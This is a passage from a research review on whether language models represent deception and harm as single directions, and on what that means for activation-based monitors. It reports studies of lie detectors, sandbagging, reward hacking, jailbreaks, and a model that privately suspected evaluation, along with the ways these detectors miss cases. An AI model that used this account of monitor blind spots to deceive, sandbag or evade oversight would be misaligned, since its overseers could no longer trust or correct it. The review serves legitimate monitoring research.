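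Ying and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason their general direction might be good for detection but not for steering. Leaving some kinds of lie out of training and then testing on them can distinguish the explanations. Anthropic did this with models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. Their AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The score on new kinds is too high for the lies to have nothing in common, but too low for them to share a single clean feature.

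*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares four ideas about what probes detect in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes could be detecting one direction, a subspace with several dimensions, a cone (the nonnegative sums of several directions), or only entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next. The study rejects the entropy explanation because probe scores were only moderately correlated with entropy, at 0.454 or less, and removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

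The study also rejects a single direction for deception. One-dimensional probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Yet the study found no statistically significant subspace for any one kind of deception, and its abstract reports no conclusion about the cone. The proposed explanation is that the signal is spread over many features, each too weak to stand out. As a hypothetical example, if independent, normally distributed features each have an AUROC of 0.70, the sum of five has an AUROC of about 0.88, and the sum of ten about 0.95.

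A linear probe on five dimensions still uses a single direction, because it computes one weighted sum of the activation. Linear probes on the full activations scored at least 0.998 on clean data. So the result is compatible with a single direction separating deceptive from honest text. It does show that this direction isn't one of the main ways in which activations vary, and the study found that it doesn't transfer between kinds of deception.

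The study's probes also failed when the style of the text changed. Adding examples in several styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. Unlike the joint training by Ying and colleagues, this is a success on held-out data, but the held-out data contained new styles and no new kinds of deception.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tested the idea of a cone directly, but only for simple facts. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They searched for directions that would make the model accept false statements when added and reject true ones when removed, without affecting answers to unrelated requests in either case.

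For each model they found up to five such directions at right angles to one another. The nonnegative sums of these directions form a cone. They drew random sums from the five-dimensional cone and removed each sum from the activations, which flipped all the correct answers in Qwen 2.5 7B and 97 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The extra directions were much less effective in smaller models, and in Gemma 2 2B the five-dimensional cone flipped only 27 per cent. A similar search found no meaningful cone for sentiment, so the method doesn't work for every concept.

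These directions affect the answers, but they may not represent truth. A direction that simply made the model more likely to say yes would pass the first two tests. The effect extended to other ways of answering, such as "true" and "false", and sometimes to words in other languages, but all of these express agreement or disagreement. Asking whether each statement is false would separate the two explanations, because a truth direction should then push the model towards "No". Finding five directions at right angles also isn't strong evidence that truth has five components, since the search required the directions to be at right angles.

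### One probe for all lies or one for each?

If kinds of deception have different representations, matched probes should do better than a universal one. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types from an existing taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, along with pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B:

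| Method | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| One probe, chosen on a separate sample | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper limit, because the highest of 16 scores is partly luck. To estimate this effect, the researchers chose the best probe using half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. They also generated artificial examples of each type. The probe designed for a type was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases (three would be expected by chance), and it beat the original probe in 12. Matching the probe to the type therefore helps, but the types aren't fully separate.

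The probes' scores confirm the overlap. Fifteen of the 16 probes fell into three groups with correlated scores, and only the counterfeiting probe belonged to no group. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were the most closely related, with an average correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the model has a few broad directions for deception rather than one for each type. But the groups may not reflect how the model represents deception, since white lies and forgery seem to have little in common.

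Changing the instructions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while changing the facts accounted for 2.5 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes detect intent rather than content. But the instruction is the only difference between the two halves of the training data, so changing it would affect performance just as much if the probes detected the effect of being told to deceive, whether or not the model then adopts that aim. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Even probes trained with the best-matched instructions miss much of the information that a linear probe can use in those datasets, although some of it may be specific to the dataset.

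In the agent study mentioned at the start of this section, Zhang, Yan and their co-workers also trained separate probes for falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a material fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). On transcripts of real runs by Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and all three together scored 0.943. However, 37 of the 39 deceptive runs were falsifications, so these scores provide little evidence about omissions. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. The probes may show that a model reading the transcript can recognise a false report, but they can't show what Gemini believed or intended when it wrote one.

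### Dictionary features and raw activations

None of these probes uses learned features. If a sparse autoencoder had isolated deception from tone, topic and format, a probe on its features might avoid the confounds that mislead a probe on raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 27B with a dictionary of 131,072 features. The table gives AUROCs for the same four kinds of lie as before. In each pair, the first number is for raw activations and the second for SAE features:

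| What the model lies about | Trained on the general mixture | Trained on this kind of lie, with the follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The right-hand column suggests that the dictionary preserves nearly all the information the probes can use, which agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found for other concepts. The left-hand column shows no benefit for transfer. A general deception feature could still exist, because a probe may rely on other features that also separate the training examples. The probes could use every feature in the dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show how many features deception needs. The researchers also didn't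 check whether any features labelled "deception" were active on these lies.

### Which account fits deception?

On the simplest linear account, a probe trained on one good sample of lies should work on the others. The reversed scores and the failures on sycophancy are strong evidence against this. A weaker version, in which the concept is a sum of several directions, fits the results much better. It explains why joint training succeeds, why matched probes gain more than a universal one, and why new kinds of lie remain difficult. But it is also easier to satisfy, because a long enough sum can cover any list of examples. We do not yet know whether the sum for deception is short and stable.

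A hierarchy also explains some of the pattern, with general directions as parents and specific ones as refinements. But in a tree, each kind of falsehood would have only one line of parents, and Ying and colleagues found overlapping groups. The feature for Einstein similarly belonged under both scientists and Germans. Sycophantic agreement might belong partly with false statements and partly with attempts to please.

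There is little evidence so far that models represent deception as a curved surface. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe that uses products of pairs of activation values, which lets it draw a curved boundary. Its average AUROC across the four tests and two layers was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for a linear probe. This is only weak evidence against a manifold, because a more flexible probe can also learn more quirks of its training data. Nobody has varied deception by degrees and looked for a path in the activations, as others did with temperature and sunlight.

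The idea that deception is a relation between features also remains largely untested. A direct experiment would independently vary a model's representations of what is true and of what the listener will come to believe. If one direction separated cases where the two differ from cases where they match, even on new topics, the model would have a feature for deception, or at least for a central part of it. If separating these cases required reading the two representations separately and comparing them, even a very good dictionary of features would have no entry for deception.

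## Whether harm has one representation

Some of the lies in the previous section were replies to requests for hazardous information. They came from "harmful" prompts, although the replies themselves gave nothing dangerous away. Researchers use the word for at least four things:

- A harmful request asks for help with something damaging, such as fraud.
- Harmful text does damage itself, whoever writes it. Hate speech and dangerously wrong medical advice are examples.
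- A refusal is the model's decision not to help.
- A moral judgement is the model's assessment of whether an act is wrong.

These often go together, but they can come apart:

| Case | Harmful request | Harmful text | Refusal | Wrong act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with money laundering, and the model declines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the model declines | No | No | Yes | No |
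| A patient asks about a dose, and the model suggests one that is dangerously high | No | Yes | No | No |
| A user who betrayed a friend asks how to apologise, and the model helps | No | No | No | Yes |

### Recognising a harmful request and declining it

Many studies compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a direction that separates them could represent either. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore also looked at harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

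Chat models add a few tokens after the user's text to mark where it ends. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these added tokens. At each position, they computed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster was closer to accepted harmful requests and which was closer to refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, both kinds were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the added tokens, both were closer to the cluster that matched whether the model had refused them.

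The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so that test couldn't show that the directions represented different things. To make recognizing harm and refusing lead to different answers, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

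A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction seems to promote words with a negative or refusing meaning. This makes the test less conclusive about refusal. If the refusal direction also made the request seem more harmful, its push towards "No" could hide that effect. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid the problem.

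The low cosine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two directions that both separate harmful from harmless requests, at the same layer of four chat models. One used the highest value that each entry of the activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The other used only the last token before the reply, where researchers usually look for refusal. The directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3), yet each detected harmful requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the other's kind of activation. A large angle between two directions can therefore result from where researchers read the activations. The behaviour of the exceptions is better evidence for two separate variables.

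Llorente-Saguer also found the harm signal in base models, which have had no post-training. Within each family of models, the best method's AUROC varied by at most 0.013 between the base model and its later versions. So a model's activations can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before the model learns to refuse.

### Adding moral judgement

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the comparison to moral judgement in four open models: OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS. The harm direction is the difference in average activation between harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones, such as embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. The refusal direction is the difference in average activation between requests that the model refuses and requests that it accepts. For morality, Reblitz-Richardson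 calculated the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences in each of three datasets, and used the subspace that the three differences span.

In GPT-OSS, the harm direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a d-prime of 5.01, meaning that the two groups' average scores were about five within-group standard deviations apart. If the scores in each group were bell-shaped and equally spread, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 0.6 per cent of each group.

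The harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, or an angle of about 81 degrees. Its overlap with the moral subspace was 0.18, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. This overlap is the length of the direction's projection onto the subspace divided by the direction's full length. The paper concludes that about 85 per cent of the harm direction lies outside the moral subspace in GPT-OSS and some other reasoning models. But the parts inside and outside are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to 1, not the lengths themselves. Squaring the overlap puts only 3 per cent of the direction in GPT-OSS inside the subspace. The figure for OLMo-3 is 0.46, which gives about 21 per cent if it is the same kind of ratio.

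However, the model could still treat harm as a moral matter even if the overlap is small. The subspace comes from comparing moral sentences with neutral ones, and the paper's examples of moral sentences include good deeds, such as returning extra change to a cashier. Suppose a kind act is at (1, 1), a cruel act at (1, −1) and a neutral one at (0, 0). The average moral act minus the neutral one is (1, 0), while the cruel act minus the kind one is (0, −2). These two differences are at right angles, even though the second separates wrong acts from right ones. The subspace may represent whether a text raises a moral issue more than it represents whether an act is right or wrong.

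A second comparison avoids this problem by using the model's verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between activations just before the model approves of something and just before it disapproves. The cosine of this direction with the refusal direction was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. Activations at this token vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, where unrelated directions often have cosines at least as large as those in OLMo-3 and Llama. The results therefore show no detectable link between refusal and judgement. This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which describes the OLMo-3 and Llama results as active separation.

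An intervention on OLMo-3 gives more direct evidence. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how far the model's refusal and judgement signals moved. The swap was then limited to a growing number of moral directions. The table gives the share of the full effect that remained:

| Moral directions swapped | Judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
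| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping the harm direction alone produced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, so refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on harm and only slightly on the rest of the moral content. But there were few pairs, and the confidence interval for one estimate of the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. In Llama, the same kind of swap had similar effects on refusal (0.85) and judgement (0.79), so the relation between the variables differs between models.

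No one has run this test on GPT-OSS, so the evidence for what its refusals depend on is only correlational. The cosine between its refusal and harm directions also depends on where in the text they are measured. It is 0.977 at the end of the request, but mainly because both directions are computed from the same examples. In the model's written reasoning, it is 0.49. The 0.16 above compares the harm direction at the end of the request with the refusal direction at a later position.

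Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the task with "Certainly" and "No". Adding the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in a larger Qwen model and 23 per cent in Llama. In a rerun of the Llama test that included a random direction of matched strength for comparison, the harm direction reversed no replies.

### Do violence, fraud and hate share a direction?

In a hierarchical account, harmful requests in general have a parent direction, and each kind of harm adds a refinement to it. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the squared length of the 55 probe directions. This looks like a very large parent component with tiny refinements for each kind of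 harm.

The probes' training data could produce the same result. Each probe was trained on ten prompts about one kind of harm and the same ten harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Suppose the harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0), violence at (5, 1, 0) and fraud at (5, 0, 1). One direction then accounts for 98 per cent of the total squared length of the two differences from the harmless prompts, but the second and third numbers still separate violence from fraud. The large first number might represent harm, or it might only represent a difference from Alpaca instructions.

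Some evidence suggests that the probes learned something other than harm. A weapons probe in one layer and a data-theft probe in another shared nine of the ten words that activated them most strongly, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 on familiar data to 0.65 on other datasets. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes. These were still accurate, so even a single kind of harm wasn't confined to one direction.

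*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, a 2026 paper that uses the same taxonomy, is better designed for this purpose because it matches harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. For example, it pairs a request to copy a colleague's private files with a request to back up one's own.

Matched comparisons of moral categories suggest a much smaller shared parent. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on moral sentences, each paired with a neutral counterpart. The probes covered six categories from a theory in moral psychology, including care versus harm, fairness versus cheating and loyalty versus betrayal. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. If each direction were the sum of the same parent and its own refinement, all at right angles to one another,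 the parent would supply about 26 per cent of the squared length. However, these categories are broader than kinds of harm, the main model was small, and noise from using only 32 training pairs per category could have lowered the cosines. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along directions for such categories reliably shifts a model's moral outputs.

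Maruyama and Pace followed seven kinds of harmful request through 39 stages of OLMo-3's training in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*. Violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime had similar directions, privacy violations had a more distinct one, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. A shared part with lasting differences fits a hierarchy. But some of this pattern was present before training, when the model's weights were random, and the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with very high AUROCs. Untrained weights can't represent harm, so the directions must have picked up differences in wording. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUROCs to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but hardly affected violence and privacy. The untrained model scored near chance only when the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful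 ones.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance and found that refusal isn't confined to one direction either.

Sparse autoencoders also suggest that harm has general and specific parts. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal. Some features were common to all seven kinds of harm they examined, and others were specific to a few. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one feature that covers nearly every kind of harm, from ethnic stereotypes to crypto scams, and another that mainly covers political disinformation and defamation.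 Its features also divide harm by what someone wants to do (create, distribute or disclose something) and by how they ask (with a direct order or through a story). A request for disinformation framed as a story would fit several of these categories, so the features don't form a simple tree.

One model can also represent a single kind of harm in several ways. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared posts about self-harm with other posts in four models, and found that the direction separating them rotates substantially between early and late layers. In Gemma, a probe on the whole activation distinguished the two groups well, although they were not far apart along the direction between their averages, so the signal there seems to be spread over many dimensions.

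The evidence that different kinds of harm share something inside the model is stronger when the model writes the harmful text itself. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights a model uses to write one kind of harmful text, such as malware, substantially reduces other kinds, such as hate speech. Those weights are largely separate from the ones that ordinary tasks need. This shows a shared mechanism for producing harmful text, but not that the mechanism's activations lie along one direction.

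*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the directions in which activations vary most and found that harmful prompts didn't consistently resemble one another more than they resembled useful ones. This is compatible with accurate probes, because a method that looks only at the largest variations could easily miss a harm direction. Llorente-Saguer's, for example, was about 82 degrees from the direction in which harmless prompts vary most.

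### What a feature named "harmful" may track

Someone who names a feature from its most active examples might see only criminal requests that the model refused. The label "harmful" would fit those examples, but so would "request", "refusal" or "wrong act". The other rows of the table at the start of this section can distinguish between these labels. Activity on the frozen program suggests that the feature represents refusal, activity on the dangerous dose suggests harmful text, and activity on the betrayed friend suggests moral judgement. A feature that is active only on the money-laundering request is more likely to represent harmful requests.

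It might also represent none of the four. In the collections Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful prompts all ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't, so punctuation alone separated them almost perfectly until Llorente-Saguer removed it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Topic can have a similar effect on refusal. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the feature that most influenced whether a model refused a prompt about hugging was one for sexual content.

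A policy might forbid "harmful output" without distinguishing these variables, and a developer could then choose a detector for the wrong one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) builds its harm direction from a model's own harmful and harmless responses, which is closer to what such a policy covers. A detector trained on requests would probably miss the dangerous dose, because the patient's question was harmless.

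## What each account implies for monitoring

Developers can monitor a model by reading its output, including any reasoning it writes before answering, but this may catch less as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and concludes that monitoring activations has become more urgent.

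The linear, hierarchical and manifold accounts lead to different choices about what a monitor should measure, and so to different detectors. They also differ on which cases a detector would miss, and those are the cases to test before relying on it.

### One direction for the whole concept

If a concept is a single direction, one linear probe is enough, and it costs very little to run.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports success with this approach. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't want, such as copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. Goodfire found a direction by comparing average activations on simple artificial code examples. The web texts that lay furthest along it included one about computers designed to be fast only in speed tests and one about a program that cheated by hiding information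 it would need later. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and the probes generalized well beyond their training data.

The web texts show what the direction responds to, but not how many cases it misses. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of the runs it examined. A monitor for something much rarer would need to raise far fewer false alarms to be useful.

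The main risk is that the concept has several kinds with different directions. Suppose it has k kinds, and each moves the activation 4 units along its own direction, at right angles to the others. Activations also vary randomly in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe matched to one kind has an AUROC of 0.998 for that kind. A single linear probe for the whole concept has to add up the k readings, with equal weights if it is to treat the kinds alike. Only one reading contains the signal, but all k contribute noise, and the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of √k. The AUROC is therefore

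Φ(4 / √(2k))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a normally distributed number is less than t standard deviations above its average. This gives 0.92 for k = 4 and 0.76 for k = 16.

The alternative is to run all k matched probes and raise an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. The signal stays at full strength, but a harmless case now has k chances to cause a false alarm. The table compares the two designs for k = 16:

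| Detector | False alarms | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 16 matched probes, threshold 3 | 2.1% | 84% |
| Equal-weight sum, set to the same false-alarm rate | 2.1% | 15% |
| 16 matched probes, threshold 3.76 | 0.135% | 59% |
| Equal-weight sum, set to the same false-alarm rate | 0.135% | 2.3% |

With a threshold of 3, a single probe raises a false alarm on 0.135 per cent of harmless cases, so 16 probes together raise almost 16 times as many. Raising the threshold removes the extra false alarms, and the probes still catch far more than the sum does. This advantage shrinks if the kinds share part of their direction or if the signal is much stronger than the noise. One of these conditions probably holds for the types of falsehood that Ying and colleagues studied, since a single probe trained on all of them did about as well as the best individual probes.

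With a sparse autoencoder, one weighted sum could provide much of the same benefit. The encoder sets weak readings to zero before the sum, so the features for the 15 absent kinds would usually contribute nothing instead of noise. This is a good reason to sum feature strengths instead of raw readings, but only if each kind has a clean feature.

### Kinds that nobody included

Matched probes also require a list of the kinds. Checking whether a detector works on unlisted kinds requires leaving whole kinds out of training, because a random test sample will contain only familiar kinds.

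Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran this check for lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, the Anthropic study mentioned earlier in which detectors did much worse on new kinds of lie. They asked models questions under neutral conditions, asked the same questions again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the first ones. They used 12 settings, including threats, role-play and users with strong opinions, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They then trained Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied.

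Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and adding more datasets didn't help the detectors catch new kinds of lie. Training on one kind of sandbagging, or feigned inability, helped them detect another, deliberately bad play at chess, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting.

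These detectors were whole models with adjusted weights, not probes on activations, so the study doesn't directly test any account of how models represent deception. The labels were also uncertain, and about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies. In one setting, the model chose an incorrect answer marked with a star, then invented a reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose that answer. If so, the activations during the explanation may not contain the fact that the label refers to, in which case no detector could read it there.

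Asking a larger model whether a conversation contained a lie often worked better. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on this task. Models of every size did better when asked about another AI than about themselves. The high scores may partly reflect the labels, which also came from a language model reading transcripts, since two such models are likely to agree. Even so, anyone who proposes an activation monitor should compare it with a capable model that reads the text.

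### A broad feature and its children

On the hierarchical account, a monitor should use the broad feature and its narrower features, because absorption can turn the broad feature off. In the earlier example, dogs activated only a "dog" feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41, so a monitor that checks only the "animal" feature misses every dog.

One remedy is to raise an alarm when the parent feature or any of its children is active. This requires a complete list of children that excludes merely related features. For example, a monitor for scientists that included a feature for Germany because of its link to Einstein would raise many false alarms.

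Another remedy is to weight each feature by the dot product between its direction and the parent feature's direction. "Animal" then has a weight of 1 and "dog" a weight of 0.71. A cow scores 1, and a dog also scores 1 (1.41 × 0.71), because the weighting recovers the part of "animal" that the "dog" feature absorbed.

However, this sum is the same as measuring the reconstructed activation along the parent's direction, apart from a constant. A linear probe can make the same measurement on the original activation without reconstruction error, so the dictionary adds nothing to this detector if the direction is already known.

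To check for absorption, one can collect positive examples on which the parent feature is inactive and look for narrow features that are active on them. After adding those features to the detector, one needs fresh examples to see whether it still misses cases. Chanin and colleagues could do this thoroughly for first letters because the labels were indisputable. For harmful requests, the thoroughness of the check depends on how varied the examples are.

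In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of detectors for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The detectors were meant to work even when users added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained the detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them with others. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

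| Detector | On the training examples | On new datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Best single feature | Didn't fit them | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Fitted them | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The hierarchical account would predict the failure of 20 features on new jailbreaks if each jailbreak changed which narrow features were active. But a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new cases than one on the original activation, which suggests that the dictionary had lost relevant information. If so, choosing better features would not close the whole gap. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

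Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model has a concept of harmful intent that the dictionary missed or the linear probe had combined many smaller concepts. The test and other negative results, including those from sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

### A region instead of a direction

If a concept is a curved surface, one feature covers only part of it. A monitor for extreme temperatures that used only the feature for cold weather would miss every heatwave. A detector would more naturally use a group of features or a boundary around a region of the surface. Plotting its misses against position on the surface tests its coverage, because a run of misses at neighbouring values indicates a missing feature.

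A linear probe can read some regions easily but cannot read others at all. For example, the seven days of the week might lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). A linear probe with a threshold divides the plane with a straight line and counts everything on one side as positive. The line cuts the circle into two arcs, so the probe can only pick out consecutive days. To detect "Saturday or Sunday", the probe can measure along the direction halfway between them. Both days score 0.90, Monday and Friday score 0.22, and the rest score below zero, so a threshold of 0.5 works.

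No straight line can separate Tuesday and Saturday from the other days, because any arc that contains both also contains either Sunday and Monday or Wednesday through Friday.

Squaring a reading solves the problem. Tuesday and Saturday are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so they give strong readings of opposite sign along the direction (0.43, 0.90):

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
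|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Squared | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the squared reading selects exactly the two days. If the activation is (x₁, x₂), the squared reading is about 0.19x₁² + 0.78x₁x₂ + 0.81x₂². The middle term multiplies two coordinates, which a linear probe can't do.

Features that tile the circle would also work. If one feature is active only on Tuesday and another only on Saturday, the sum of their strengths detects either day, because the encoder has already applied the non-linear step. With the diluted features that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, the sum would need more terms and more carefully chosen weights.

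### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built detectors from such products. A second-degree version computes

s = w₀ + w·x + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²

and compares s with a threshold. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further term squares the reading along a learned direction uᵣ and gives it a weight λᵣ, which may be negative. Higher-degree versions add cubes, fourth powers and so on. This form keeps the probe small. An activation with 4,000 entries has about 8 million pairs of different entries, but 64 learned directions need only about 256,000 numbers.

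The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add the higher-degree terms one degree at a time. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the higher-degree terms only for doubtful cases.

The products could matter for detecting deception. In the locked-door example, no weighted sum of the two features could reveal a mismatch between statement and belief, but adding their product to the sum is enough. If the features' strengths are s and b, each 0 or 1, then s + b − 2sb is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

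So far, the gains in tests have been small. Oldfield and colleagues trained fifth-degree probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection that includes many prompts written to get past safeguards. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

| Model | Linear, validation data | Linear, test data | Polynomial, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
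| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear probe on the test data. The linear probe scored around ten points or more lower on the test data than on validation data from the same collection as its training data, so the change of data mattered far more than the shape of the boundary. The polynomial probe gained more on some kinds of harm, with up to 10 per cent higher accuracy in some models, as we would expect if only some kinds need a curved boundary.

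A more flexible boundary can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Adding terms didn't always improve the scores, and when Moustafa and colleagues tried a curved probe on new kinds of lie, it did slightly worse than a linear one. One can test whether the products capture part of the concept by comparing the two probes on cases from a new source, since a gain that appears only on familiar data is probably overfitting.

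### Neurons as detectors

The probes above need labelled examples, which are hardest to get for the behaviours people most want to catch. If single neurons are readable, someone could instead choose neurons by their descriptions and use them as monitors without further training.

Shone and Dunlap tested this on harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that make them fire, automated descriptions of them and what they add to the model's output. The resulting detectors generally beat searches for keywords or similar text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful when no labels exist.

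Neurons may also be a worse place than attention heads to detect some concepts. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared the outputs of attention heads with those of the neuron layers (MLPs) in 36 versions of language models. Averaged over layers, probes detected harmfulness better from the attention outputs in all 36. The neurons' outputs also contained information about harm, but adding them to the activation generally didn't make harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones.

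The same paper found that in all 18 models trained to follow instructions, neurons contributed more than attention to the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless prompts. The neurons' largest contributions came near the end of the network. A neuron chosen because it fires on dangerous requests may therefore be part of the refusal, and it could stay off when a jailbreak succeeds. Testing it on harmful requests that the model accepts would show whether it does.

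### Written descriptions as detectors

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences, so it doesn't need labels or a choice of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although its output didn't mention this. Researchers could have looked for this with a probe only if they had thought of it beforehand.

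Because the descriptions can be false, the auditors checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In routine monitoring, it would make sense to describe only the activations flagged by a detector that uses less compute, and to treat each description as a lead to investigate. If a description mentions a plan to mislead the user, an investigator could train a probe for that plan, or remove the relevant part of the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

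### Detectors in everyday use

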